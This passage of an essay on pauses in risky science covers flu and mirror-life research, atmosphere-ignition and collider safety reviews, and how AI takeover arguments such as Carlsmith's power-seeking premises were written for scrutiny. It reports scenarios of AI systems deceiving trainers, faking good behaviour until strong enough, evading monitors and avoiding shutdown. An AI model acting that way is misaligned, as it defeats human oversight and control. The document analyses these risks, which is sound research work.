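Nobody found a practical way to give the details only to those who needed them. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reversed its advice in March, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing new information, including that Fouchier's ferrets had not died when they caught the virus through the air. The members supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously but Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, who dissented, complained that the meeting had been weighted towards people with an interest in publication. Both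 papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted about a year. It ended in January 2013 for researchers in countries that had settled their safety rules, and the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017. The pause shows that scientists will sometimes stop without accepting the argument for stopping. It is weaker evidence that secret review resolves disagreements about publication, since a third of the voting experts still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper after reading it.

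### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each. Natural DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed, as Stanford University (2024) explains. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

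Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. If the bacterium could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

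The 38 authors published their article in *Science* together with a technical report of about 300 pages. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, summarise the report's warning that mirror organisms could fatally infect humans and drive vulnerable species to extinction. The report covers whether anyone could build mirror bacteria and what the bacteria would do, so a reader can accept one part and dispute the other. An immunologist who doubts the argument can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins without making anything that can reproduce.

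The authors placed the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build mirror bacteria, arguing that nobody should do so unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some had a professional interest in reaching the opposite conclusion. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell before she studied the risks.

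Several of the authors helped to plan meetings for 2025 in Paris, Manchester and Singapore where other scientists could scrutinise the findings. That year John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Glass was not neutral, as he was one of the 38 authors, but the dispute since then has mostly been about where to set limits on research. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, but learning to make more of them also brings a mirror cell closer. Some of the scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). A ban would be easier to enforce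 if inspectors could recognise the organisms, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) describes a possible way to detect them.

Complying has been easy so far, because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium when the authors asked people not to. It will be harder once a laboratory has most of the parts and a commercial reason to put them together.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

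In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues on the American atomic bomb project that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to discuss this privately with Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, soon concluded that Teller had made unjustified assumptions. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Bethe said later, in an interview quoted by the science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus.

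Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a secret report, LA-602. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. If losses are always greater, the burning dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that the nuclei react about as often as their size permits and that every reaction gives the greatest possible energy. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the few million degrees to which a real bomb heats the air.

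The argument in LA-602 is a good one of its kind because it replaces each unknown with a pessimistic assumption. But nobody outside the project could examine it before the first test, in July 1945. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the report to 1946, so the scientists had gone ahead on the basis of earlier calculations. LA-602 ends by recommending further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, experimenters at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates and found them lower than the report assumed. For security reasons, their superiors did not tell them directly what the measurements were for.

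The secrecy also left the public with a less accurate account of the danger than the scientists had. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. LA-602 contains no such probability, and Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any calculation could have produced one. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up. Compton apparently never corrected it, and readers could not check it against LA-602, which remained classified until the 1970s.

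### Safety reviews of particle colliders

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *Scientific American* that such a disaster was "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider.

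In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, to last long enough in tiny lumps called strangelets, to carry a negative charge and to form in the collider. They gave theoretical reasons to doubt each condition. They also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have struck its surface for billions of years, causing about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions comparable to those in an older Brookhaven accelerator. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets that came to rest there, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

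The Moon's survival can only put an upper limit on the risk, and the limit depends on assumptions about strangelets. Kent found that the first version of the review called the evidence comfortable even where it allowed a chance of disaster as high as one in 10,000. He multiplied the limits by the world's population to show why this was wrong. With six billion people alive, another group's limit of two in 100 million allows an expected 120 deaths, and the most cautious limit in the revised review, one in 100,000, allows 60,000. Kent argued that a risk policy consistent with rules on radiation would accept at most about one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> per year.

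These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Jaffe and colleagues always considered the theoretical arguments sufficient on their own, but after Kent's criticism they withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the limits and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. According to Kent, the government had approved the collider partly because of the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. Publication allowed an outsider to find the mistake, but nobody was obliged to reconsider the decision. Kent wanted such reviews to include experts with no stake in the experiment, and he wanted institutions to agree on acceptable levels of risk well beforehand.

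The European laboratory CERN had a similar problem with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the collider could make microscopic black holes. A CERN panel concluded in 2003 that these would be harmless because they would evaporate at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. A year later, two physicists wrote that it remained an open question whether real black holes evaporate this way.

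Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed that the black holes would not evaporate and calculated how fast one would grow inside the Earth. With seven or more dimensions of space and time, the black hole would take billions of years to do any harm. With five, it could take as little as about 300,000 years, so they needed another argument.

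Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC produces, but the Earth's survival was not enough to show that the LHC was safe. Any uncharged black holes the rays made would be moving so fast that they might pass straight through the Earth, while some made by the LHC's head-on collisions might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If dangerous black holes were possible, cosmic rays would have created them in these stars, and the black holes would have consumed the stars long ago. Eight known white dwarfs had suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. Since these stars still exist, Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

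Mangano worked at CERN and belonged to the group that CERN asked to review the collider's safety. At least four of the group's five members were from CERN's theory division. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, recounts that CERN's reviewers approved the paper before the public saw it, and that the conclusion grew stronger with each review. "No risk of any significance" became "no conceivable danger" in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then wrote of "excluding any possibility" of danger. Ellis and colleagues explained the problem of fast black holes and the need for dense stars, so a careful reader could work out the real argument. Someone who read only the committee's statement would have thought the proof stronger than it was.

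The paper became public in June 2008, less than three months before CERN planned to switch on the machine. In August, Plaga raised two objections in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). First, a black hole that evaporated slowly at first might grow and then radiate as much energy as 12 megatons of TNT every second, without noticeably affecting a white dwarf. Second, the lightest black holes might behave so differently from larger ones that white dwarfs would not stop them. He suggested precautions, such as raising the collider's energy gradually.

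Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection within 19 days. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), they argued that Plaga had used a formula relating a black hole's mass to its radius where it did not apply. They calculated that the power would be about a tenth of a microwatt and that he was therefore wrong by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup>. Their reply did not cover the lightest black holes. Plaga kept both objections in a revised version of his paper and attributed the disagreement to different starting assumptions.

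The physicists did not reach agreement, but they identified the formulas and assumptions on which they differed, so other physicists could judge between them. Other scientists could also reuse the method. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, applied a similar analysis to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. The LHC has not produced a disaster, but this is only weak evidence for the safety arguments, since an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would usually go well too.

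### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | What was public | Who checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A short letter naming the experiments and the concern | Biologists worldwide, then the Asilomar meeting | Work resumed in 1975 under containment rules |
| H5N1 flu, 2011–2012 | General findings at first, full papers within months | A US advisory board, then a WHO meeting | Full publication and a pause of about a year |
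| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | An article and a report of about 300 pages | Scientists in several fields, still under way | Wide agreement on the danger, dispute over where to draw the line |
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1940s | Nothing until after the war | Physicists inside the project | The test went ahead |
| RHIC, 1999–2000 | The review and its later revision | Four chosen physicists, then outside critics | The collider opened, and the authors withdrew some claims |
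| LHC, 2008 | Full calculations, about three months before start-up | CERN's reviewers, then outside physicists | The collider opened, with one critic unpersuaded |

In all three biological cases, the people asking for a halt included scientists who would have to give up their own work, which made it hard to accuse them of trying to hold back rivals. Their requests were also narrow. Berg and colleagues could persuade their field with one page because they wanted to delay only two kinds of experiment for some months. The mirror-life group, which wanted people to give up a goal indefinitely, wrote 300 pages. Anyone who calls for an open-ended halt to frontier AI is asking for more than either group did, and can expect readers to want at least as much argument.

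Six famous cases cannot show how often such appeals work. Historians remember the appeals that scientists answered and may have forgotten many that were ignored. The physics cases are also biased because a serious error in any of the safety arguments might have killed everyone who could have recorded it.

The fields were also small. The leading researchers on recombinant DNA could fit into one conference centre, and 39 flu scientists could commit most of their field to a pause. Researchers in these fields also had little money at stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech, which turned recombinant DNA into an industry, in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. A frontier AI company that stops training may lose customers and investors to a rival within months, so it has reasons to resist even an argument that its own scientists accept.

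The hazards were also easier to specify than those of advanced AI. A biologist who read the Berg letter could tell whether her planned experiment was on the list. AI researchers have no comparable list of training runs that would produce an uncontrollable system, and the amount of computing power used is only a rough substitute. Physicists could also point to the Moon and white dwarfs, which had survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to those in the collider experiments. AI researchers have no such natural evidence, so a developer who wants to show that the next model is safe has to rely on theory, on weaker models or on tests of the model itself.

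## Writing the argument so that others can check it

Because there is so little direct evidence, people who call for a pause also have to rely heavily on written reasoning. In 2010, Goertzel complained that the Singularity Institute had not written its reasoning down. Over the next fifteen years, several people tried to write the argument out properly, and some of their methods made disagreements much easier to locate than others did.

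### The argument Goertzel wrote for his opponents

The Singularity Institute had helped fund Goertzel's open-source project in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research there. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) attacked the Institute's claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a design proven to be safe will very probably end the human race. He held several radical ideas himself, but unlike the Institute, he was not telling a whole research field that its success would kill everybody.

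He had at least skimmed everything that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, had written on the subject. Since he found no clear argument there, he assembled one from conversations and scattered posts. In the copy on the IEET site, it has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
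3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it. (This is a "hard takeoff".)
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably safe design will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring empathy with it. He considered human values robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no firm view on how a hard takeoff would end. He thought experiments with early systems would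 give better estimates, and that people might then decide to pause.

Writing the argument down makes a gap easy to see. Engineers don't pick minds at random, so the premise about random minds matters only if their methods are little better than picking at random. The Institute's supporters replied that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a machine. But then the argument depends on that claim, which isn't on Goertzel's list of premises. Because he had to guess what his opponents' argument was, they could always say he had guessed wrong.

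### What critics asked the Institute to publish

Three days later XiXiDu, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, the forum where many of the Institute's supporters gathered, posted a list of what the Institute ought to publish. It included the decision procedure that had led the Institute to make safe AI its top priority, the probabilities it had used, the reasoning behind them, and a summary of what AI researchers were supposed to do and why they should listen. XiXiDu argued that nobody could reassess the Institute's estimates without the variables and formulas. Another critic asked whether each step in the Institute's long argument was likely enough that the whole argument was nearly certain.

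Someone who seemed to be replying for the Institute said that such a paper would not be useful, but that XiXiDu was welcome to attempt it. XiXiDu was the wrong person to write it, because any plausible numbers XiXiDu made up would not have been the ones the Institute was acting on.

In January 2012, the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated Goertzel in public. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of things they seemed to agree on, including that human-level AI was likely this century and might end humanity. Muehlhauser then suggested that their real disagreement was about how to reason. The opening exchanges went on to cover the foundations of probability theory, the history of science and precognition, but only touched on whether a very intelligent mind could have a foolish goal. Listing agreements helps narrow a dispute, but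 Muehlhauser would have helped more by then asking which of the four premises Goertzel still rejected.

A more damaging criticism came in May from Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who explained why he would not recommend donating to the Institute. He said its arguments were "too vague" for him to rebut tightly. He could think of many replies to his own objections, but he couldn't tell which of them the Institute would defend.

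Karnofsky objected to the plan to prove an AI safe before switching it on. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He also objected that the Institute's scenario required many specific things to happen.

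Karnofsky's best-known objection was that advanced AI could work as what he called a tool, calculating which action would be best and showing the result to a person. Google Maps works this way. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. An agent, by contrast, calculates the best action and then takes it. Karnofsky had found almost nothing from the Institute on why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

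Muehlhauser had read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he answered that agents would be more powerful than tools, so people would have an incentive to build them. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent. Companies have since turned models that answer questions into agents that carry out long tasks, so he was right about the incentive. His reply was also the kind Karnofsky had asked for, because it committed the Institute to a definite claim.

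Much of the rest was less definite. Muehlhauser explained that writing up hundreds of arguments clearly takes a lot of resources, and that most of what the researchers knew had come from conversations. One reader counted at least ten places where he referred to information held elsewhere, such as in people's heads or in unwritten articles. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, but the three pieces the Institute authorised came to 13,940.

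Muehlhauser also worried that explaining more might cost the Institute money. Supporters mostly give to a charity because they feel warmly towards it, he suggested, and each further claim it makes is one more thing for them to disagree with. He wasn't sure that this was true, but any campaign that depends on donations has the same reason to stay vague. The Institute's limited staff was a fair excuse for publishing slowly. It was a poor excuse for expecting AI researchers to stop work in the meantime, because they could not examine an argument in somebody else's head. (The Institute later chose to keep much of its research private.)

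### From Bostrom to Ngo

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the first full-length answer in *Superintelligence* (2014). He named the main premises and defended them one at a time. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these help with nearly any goal. He added that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, and that it might fake good behavior until it was strong enough to stop.

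Critics now had specific claims to test. In a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who took the risk seriously, argued that these classic arguments had received surprisingly little scrutiny given their influence. Many assumed a sudden jump from modest AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. They also relied on thought experiments in which engineers first build an intelligent machine and then give it a goal, whereas in machine learning the same training shapes both a system's abilities and its goals. If progress is gradual, Garfinkel said, people should notice the problem "well before the point where it's catastrophic".

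Later that year, the AI researcher Richard Ngo reduced the case to four claims in *AGI Safety from First Principles*: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. None of these claims involves a sudden jump, so expecting gradual progress was no longer enough reason to dismiss the argument.

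### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) attaches a probability to each step of its argument, as XiXiDu had asked the Institute to do. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky led at the time.

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones are true, so he could multiply the probabilities.

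| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
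| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it highly unstable. Anyone who disagrees can change a number and see how much difference it makes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Such systems are certain to be possible by 2070 | 7.9% |
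| The chance that safe systems are much harder to build is 80% | 10.3% |
| The chance that safe systems are much harder to build is 10% | 1.3% |
| Permanent loss of power is certain to be a catastrophe | 5.4% |
| Every premise is 10 percentage points likelier, up to a maximum of 100% | 12.7% |
| Every premise is 10 percentage points less likely | 1.6% |

Two people with an hour to argue should therefore spend it on how hard it is to build safe systems rather than on whether a permanent loss of power would count as a catastrophe. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a claim is 40% or 50%, yet the last two rows show that errors of that size, if all in the same direction, change the total about eightfold.

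Other people assigned their own probabilities to the same six premises. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, got 3% overall without looking at Carlsmith's figures, then decided he had been too low on premise 4 and moved to about 4%. Invited reviewers disagreed far more. David Thorstad, a philosopher, got 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute, got more than 77%. Their estimates did not converge, but readers could see which premises they disagreed about.

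Writing out the premises also gave Carlsmith a place to answer Garfinkel. He agreed that weaker systems might misbehave first and called such incidents "warning shots", but he doubted that they would be enough. He gave three reasons, which an opponent can dispute separately. First, people may notice a problem without solving it, since a system that trainers penalise for lying may learn only to avoid lies they would detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice, so the warning shots may stop while the danger remains. Third, some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or want the profit.

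In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. A note at the front of the report gives the new total but not the premises that had changed, so readers who had followed the original calculation could not tell how he reached the new figure.

### Whether multiplying the steps understates the danger

Some critics thought the method had made Carlsmith's estimate too low. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter said that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed "like an awful lot of confidence".

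Yudkowsky calls the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to say they are 99% sure of anything, so they give each step a cautious number like 80%. Ten such steps multiply to 11%, even if each one is nearly certain. People also tend to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many of today's reassuring assumptions about our ability to control them would have failed, so the chance of worse to come should be higher than it looks now.

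The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, safe systems might be only slightly harder to build, and a careless company might cause a catastrophe anyway. For this reason, Shah's newsletter described the 5% as a lower bound, and Carlsmith would raise it by a couple of points.

Soares thought it more natural to ask what has to go right. Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that Carlsmith had asked how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The choice of question can change the estimate a lot. Suppose that survival requires four things, such as a technical solution and enough time to apply it, and that a cautious person gives each of them 80%. The chance of survival is then 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of catastrophe. If the same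 person instead listed the steps to catastrophe and gave each a cautious probability, catastrophe would look unlikely.

Carlsmith accepted that the problem was real, but replied in the discussion of the *Draft report* that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that uses fewer premises and states the argument in both positive and negative forms. This seems the right response, because if someone's list of steps to disaster gives 5% and their list of steps to safety gives 41%, 54% is unexplained, and they should find out why before publishing either figure.

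### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares argue without the multiplication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training them instead of designing them part by part, so the systems end up with drives that nobody chose. A superintelligent system with such drives would use the world's resources in ways that leave no room for people, and it would win any conflict with them. Engineers can practise on AIs too weak to kill them, but their methods have to work the first time they are used on one that could.

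They also say exactly what they want, which is an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence. To be safe, they would let nobody own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. An online supplement answers common questions chapter by chapter and contains longer versions of the arguments, so a doubtful reader knows where to look, which XiXiDu did not in 2010.

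Goertzel argued in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his review of the book, that even if an AI could in theory be intelligent without having good values, the two are not independent in practice, because the way people build and raise an AI shapes what it cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares's general answer is that understanding what your makers wanted is different from wanting it too. People know that evolution selected them for having children, and they use contraception anyway. This example shows that understanding a goal and sharing it can separate, but not how often they would if the maker were trying to keep them together. In 2010, Goertzel had to write the argument before he could reject it, but this time he could go straight to the premise he thought was false.

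The philosopher Will MacAskill also thought the comparison with evolution was weak. Developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data, test a system and retrain it if they dislike the result. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that all this testing and retraining happens on systems too weak to take over. The disagreement is therefore about whether methods that work on weaker systems will still work on much stronger ones, which researchers can at least test from one generation of models to the next.

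Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected that the book says little about AI rapidly improving itself, although Yudkowsky's older arguments had relied on this to explain why humanity would get only one chance. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that there must be a first system capable of taking over, however slowly it arrives. Harms is right, but Collier's point still has some force, because if progress is slow, the last system too weak to take over will be very similar to the first one that can, which makes practice on the weaker system more useful.

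*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, by the founders of Mechanize, criticizes the book for making almost no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Mechanize wants to automate all work, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in hot water, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. However, people know this because they have seen ice melt many times. A forecast about something nobody has seen needs support from observations along the way, and the book would be easier to check if it said which results from the next few models would count against its argument.

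### Journals and forums

Most of these exchanges took place on blogs and forums, and people have argued since at least 2012 about whether that is good enough. One of the Institute's supporters wrote that year that academic papers are a terrible way to discuss AI safety, because they take months or years to appear, paywalls keep most people out, hardly anyone reads them, and referees favour conventional ideas. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky had answered Karnofsky's long critique in about three weeks.

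Muehlhauser agreed that almost all of the thinking happened in conversation, but he defended papers as a way to report it. Writing them forced him to be clear and to cite evidence for each point. He also noted that famous scientists regularly receive supposed breakthroughs from strangers and use peer review to decide which ones to read.

Thorstad has criticised writers on existential risk for relying on reports and forum posts that bypass journals. A journal's editor picks the referees, who may have no sympathy for the author's community. People who choose to comment on a forum often share its assumptions. When critics of the Institute asked basic questions on LessWrong, they were sometimes told to read more of Yudkowsky's posts. That may have been good advice, but a referee would have told Yudkowsky to answer the questions in the paper itself.

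Ten years later, people were still having the same argument in the discussion of *Publish or perish*, a post urging AI safety researchers to write for existing academic fields. One participant thought that too many of these researchers wrote sub-par forum posts instead of aiming for the clarity that outsiders need. Another replied that some technical work is hard to explain to people who don't know the subject, and that getting papers into machine learning conferences would often not help.

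Carlsmith used both open review and academic publication for his report. He made it public in April 2021, and named reviewers with very different views published their comments and numerical estimates. A shorter version appeared in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic volume that Thorstad co-edited. Anyone who waited for the academic version before judging the argument would have waited four years, during which AI changed a great deal. A call to pause may concern models that companies will train within months, so open review by named critics has to come first. Journal review is still worth seeking for the parts of the argument that will stay relevant, such as whether training tends to produce systems that seek power.

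### Drafting a call to pause

Someone who wants to call for a pause can borrow from all these attempts. The argument should start with the demand, stating who should stop, what they should stop doing, for how long, and what would end the pause early. An author who begins with the dangers can easily write thirty pages that support several demands without proving any of them.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that an author wants every leading developer to spend twelve months without training any model on more than ten times the computing power of its largest existing one. Her argument might look like this:

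| Premise | Evidence | What would change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models above the limit could often evade the monitoring that developers use now | Moderate: monitors caught less misbehaviour in each of the last three generations of models | Monitors catch as much in the next generation as in the last |
| 2. Developers would use such models before fixing this | Strong: several have published incidents in which they did so | Developers adopt a rule against it and let outsiders check |
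| 3. Twelve months is long enough to improve monitoring substantially | Weak: five researchers' estimates | A trial project makes no progress in six months |
| 4. Enough developers would comply to prevent a less careful one from taking the lead | Weak: public statements by some of them | A leading developer refuses |

Each premise should make only one claim, in words that an opponent would use. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which statements in a numbered list about AI he denied, and Caplan (2016) answered point by point. The first statement combined the orthogonality thesis with claims about "consequentialist means-end reasoning" and "moral internalism". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but said the rest had too much jargon for him to tell whether he agreed.

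The author should then say what kind of evidence supports each premise and how strong it is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is a useful model. It restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, such as that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and that some of these systems will seek power, and examines the evidence for each. It found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public examples of a misaligned system seeking power outside of theory and experiments. A reader in 2026 could consider whether the OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets are such an example.

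The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in honestly. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI debate sceptics for eight weeks. Afterwards, the median worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. But the two groups did identify events that would bring their views closer together, such as an independent evaluator finding before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If an author can't name any event that would change her view, the evidence she cites may not be what convinced her.

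Premises 3 and 4 are about the pause rather than AI. Goertzel's reconstruction, Ngo's four claims and Carlsmith's six premises include no premises about a pause, because they were written to show that there is a danger. In the invented example, these two premises also have the weakest evidence, and the author should say so prominently, since a critic will find out anyway.

Finally, the author should invite a critic by name, preferably someone who would lose from the pause and has changed their mind in public before. Karnofsky set sensible terms for his exchange with the Institute. He showed Muehlhauser a draft, said in advance how much he would read in reply, and asked for a response that the organisation would stand behind. The author can ask her critic for a probability for each premise, then publish the answers unedited alongside the call. If the critic rejects premise 3 and she has no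 good reply, she can still ask for a shorter pause to run the trial project, since that needs much less evidence than a year-long pause.

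## Deciding what to leave out of a published argument

An author who writes out every premise so that critics can check her argument may find that one premise would help people build the systems she wants them to stop building. Suppose she thinks dangerous AI is close because two known techniques would work very well together. Nobody can test this claim unless she names the techniques, but once she does, any company that reads them can try the combination that week.

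### How true information can do harm

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) lists more than thirty kinds of information hazard. Four of them matter most to someone writing about the dangers of AI.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or, in AI, the code for a cheaper way to train a model. An idea hazard comes from the general idea alone. A competent physicist in 1940 who heard that fission could power a bomb could have worked out many of the details, and people are more likely to try something once they learn it is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because someone looking for a way to do harm has thousands of options and can learn from a warning which to try first. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people dangerous new abilities, even if nobody intends harm.

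Arguments about AI risk can easily create all four, because explaining how AI will become dangerous often means explaining how it will become more capable. A biologist can describe what a virus does to its victims without saying how to make one, but it is harder to explain why AI systems will soon improve themselves without saying which advances would make that possible.

Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide it may infer that it is valuable. The US government justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures did not support this. Soviet planners guessed that the Americans had a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready.

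Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing about it, and warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. People with access to secrets gain status from them, so outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say secrecy is necessary. He also described a norm hazard, the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of telling the truth.

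### Three policies of secrecy

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had been criticised for years for publishing too little. In its *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

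MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Soares could not predict whether a breakthrough in alignment would also make AI more capable. He thought MIRI should share its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation and so makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If they were more like probability theory, which was central to the invention of modern machine learning, publishing them could lead to dangerous AI sooner, and the effect might take years to appear.

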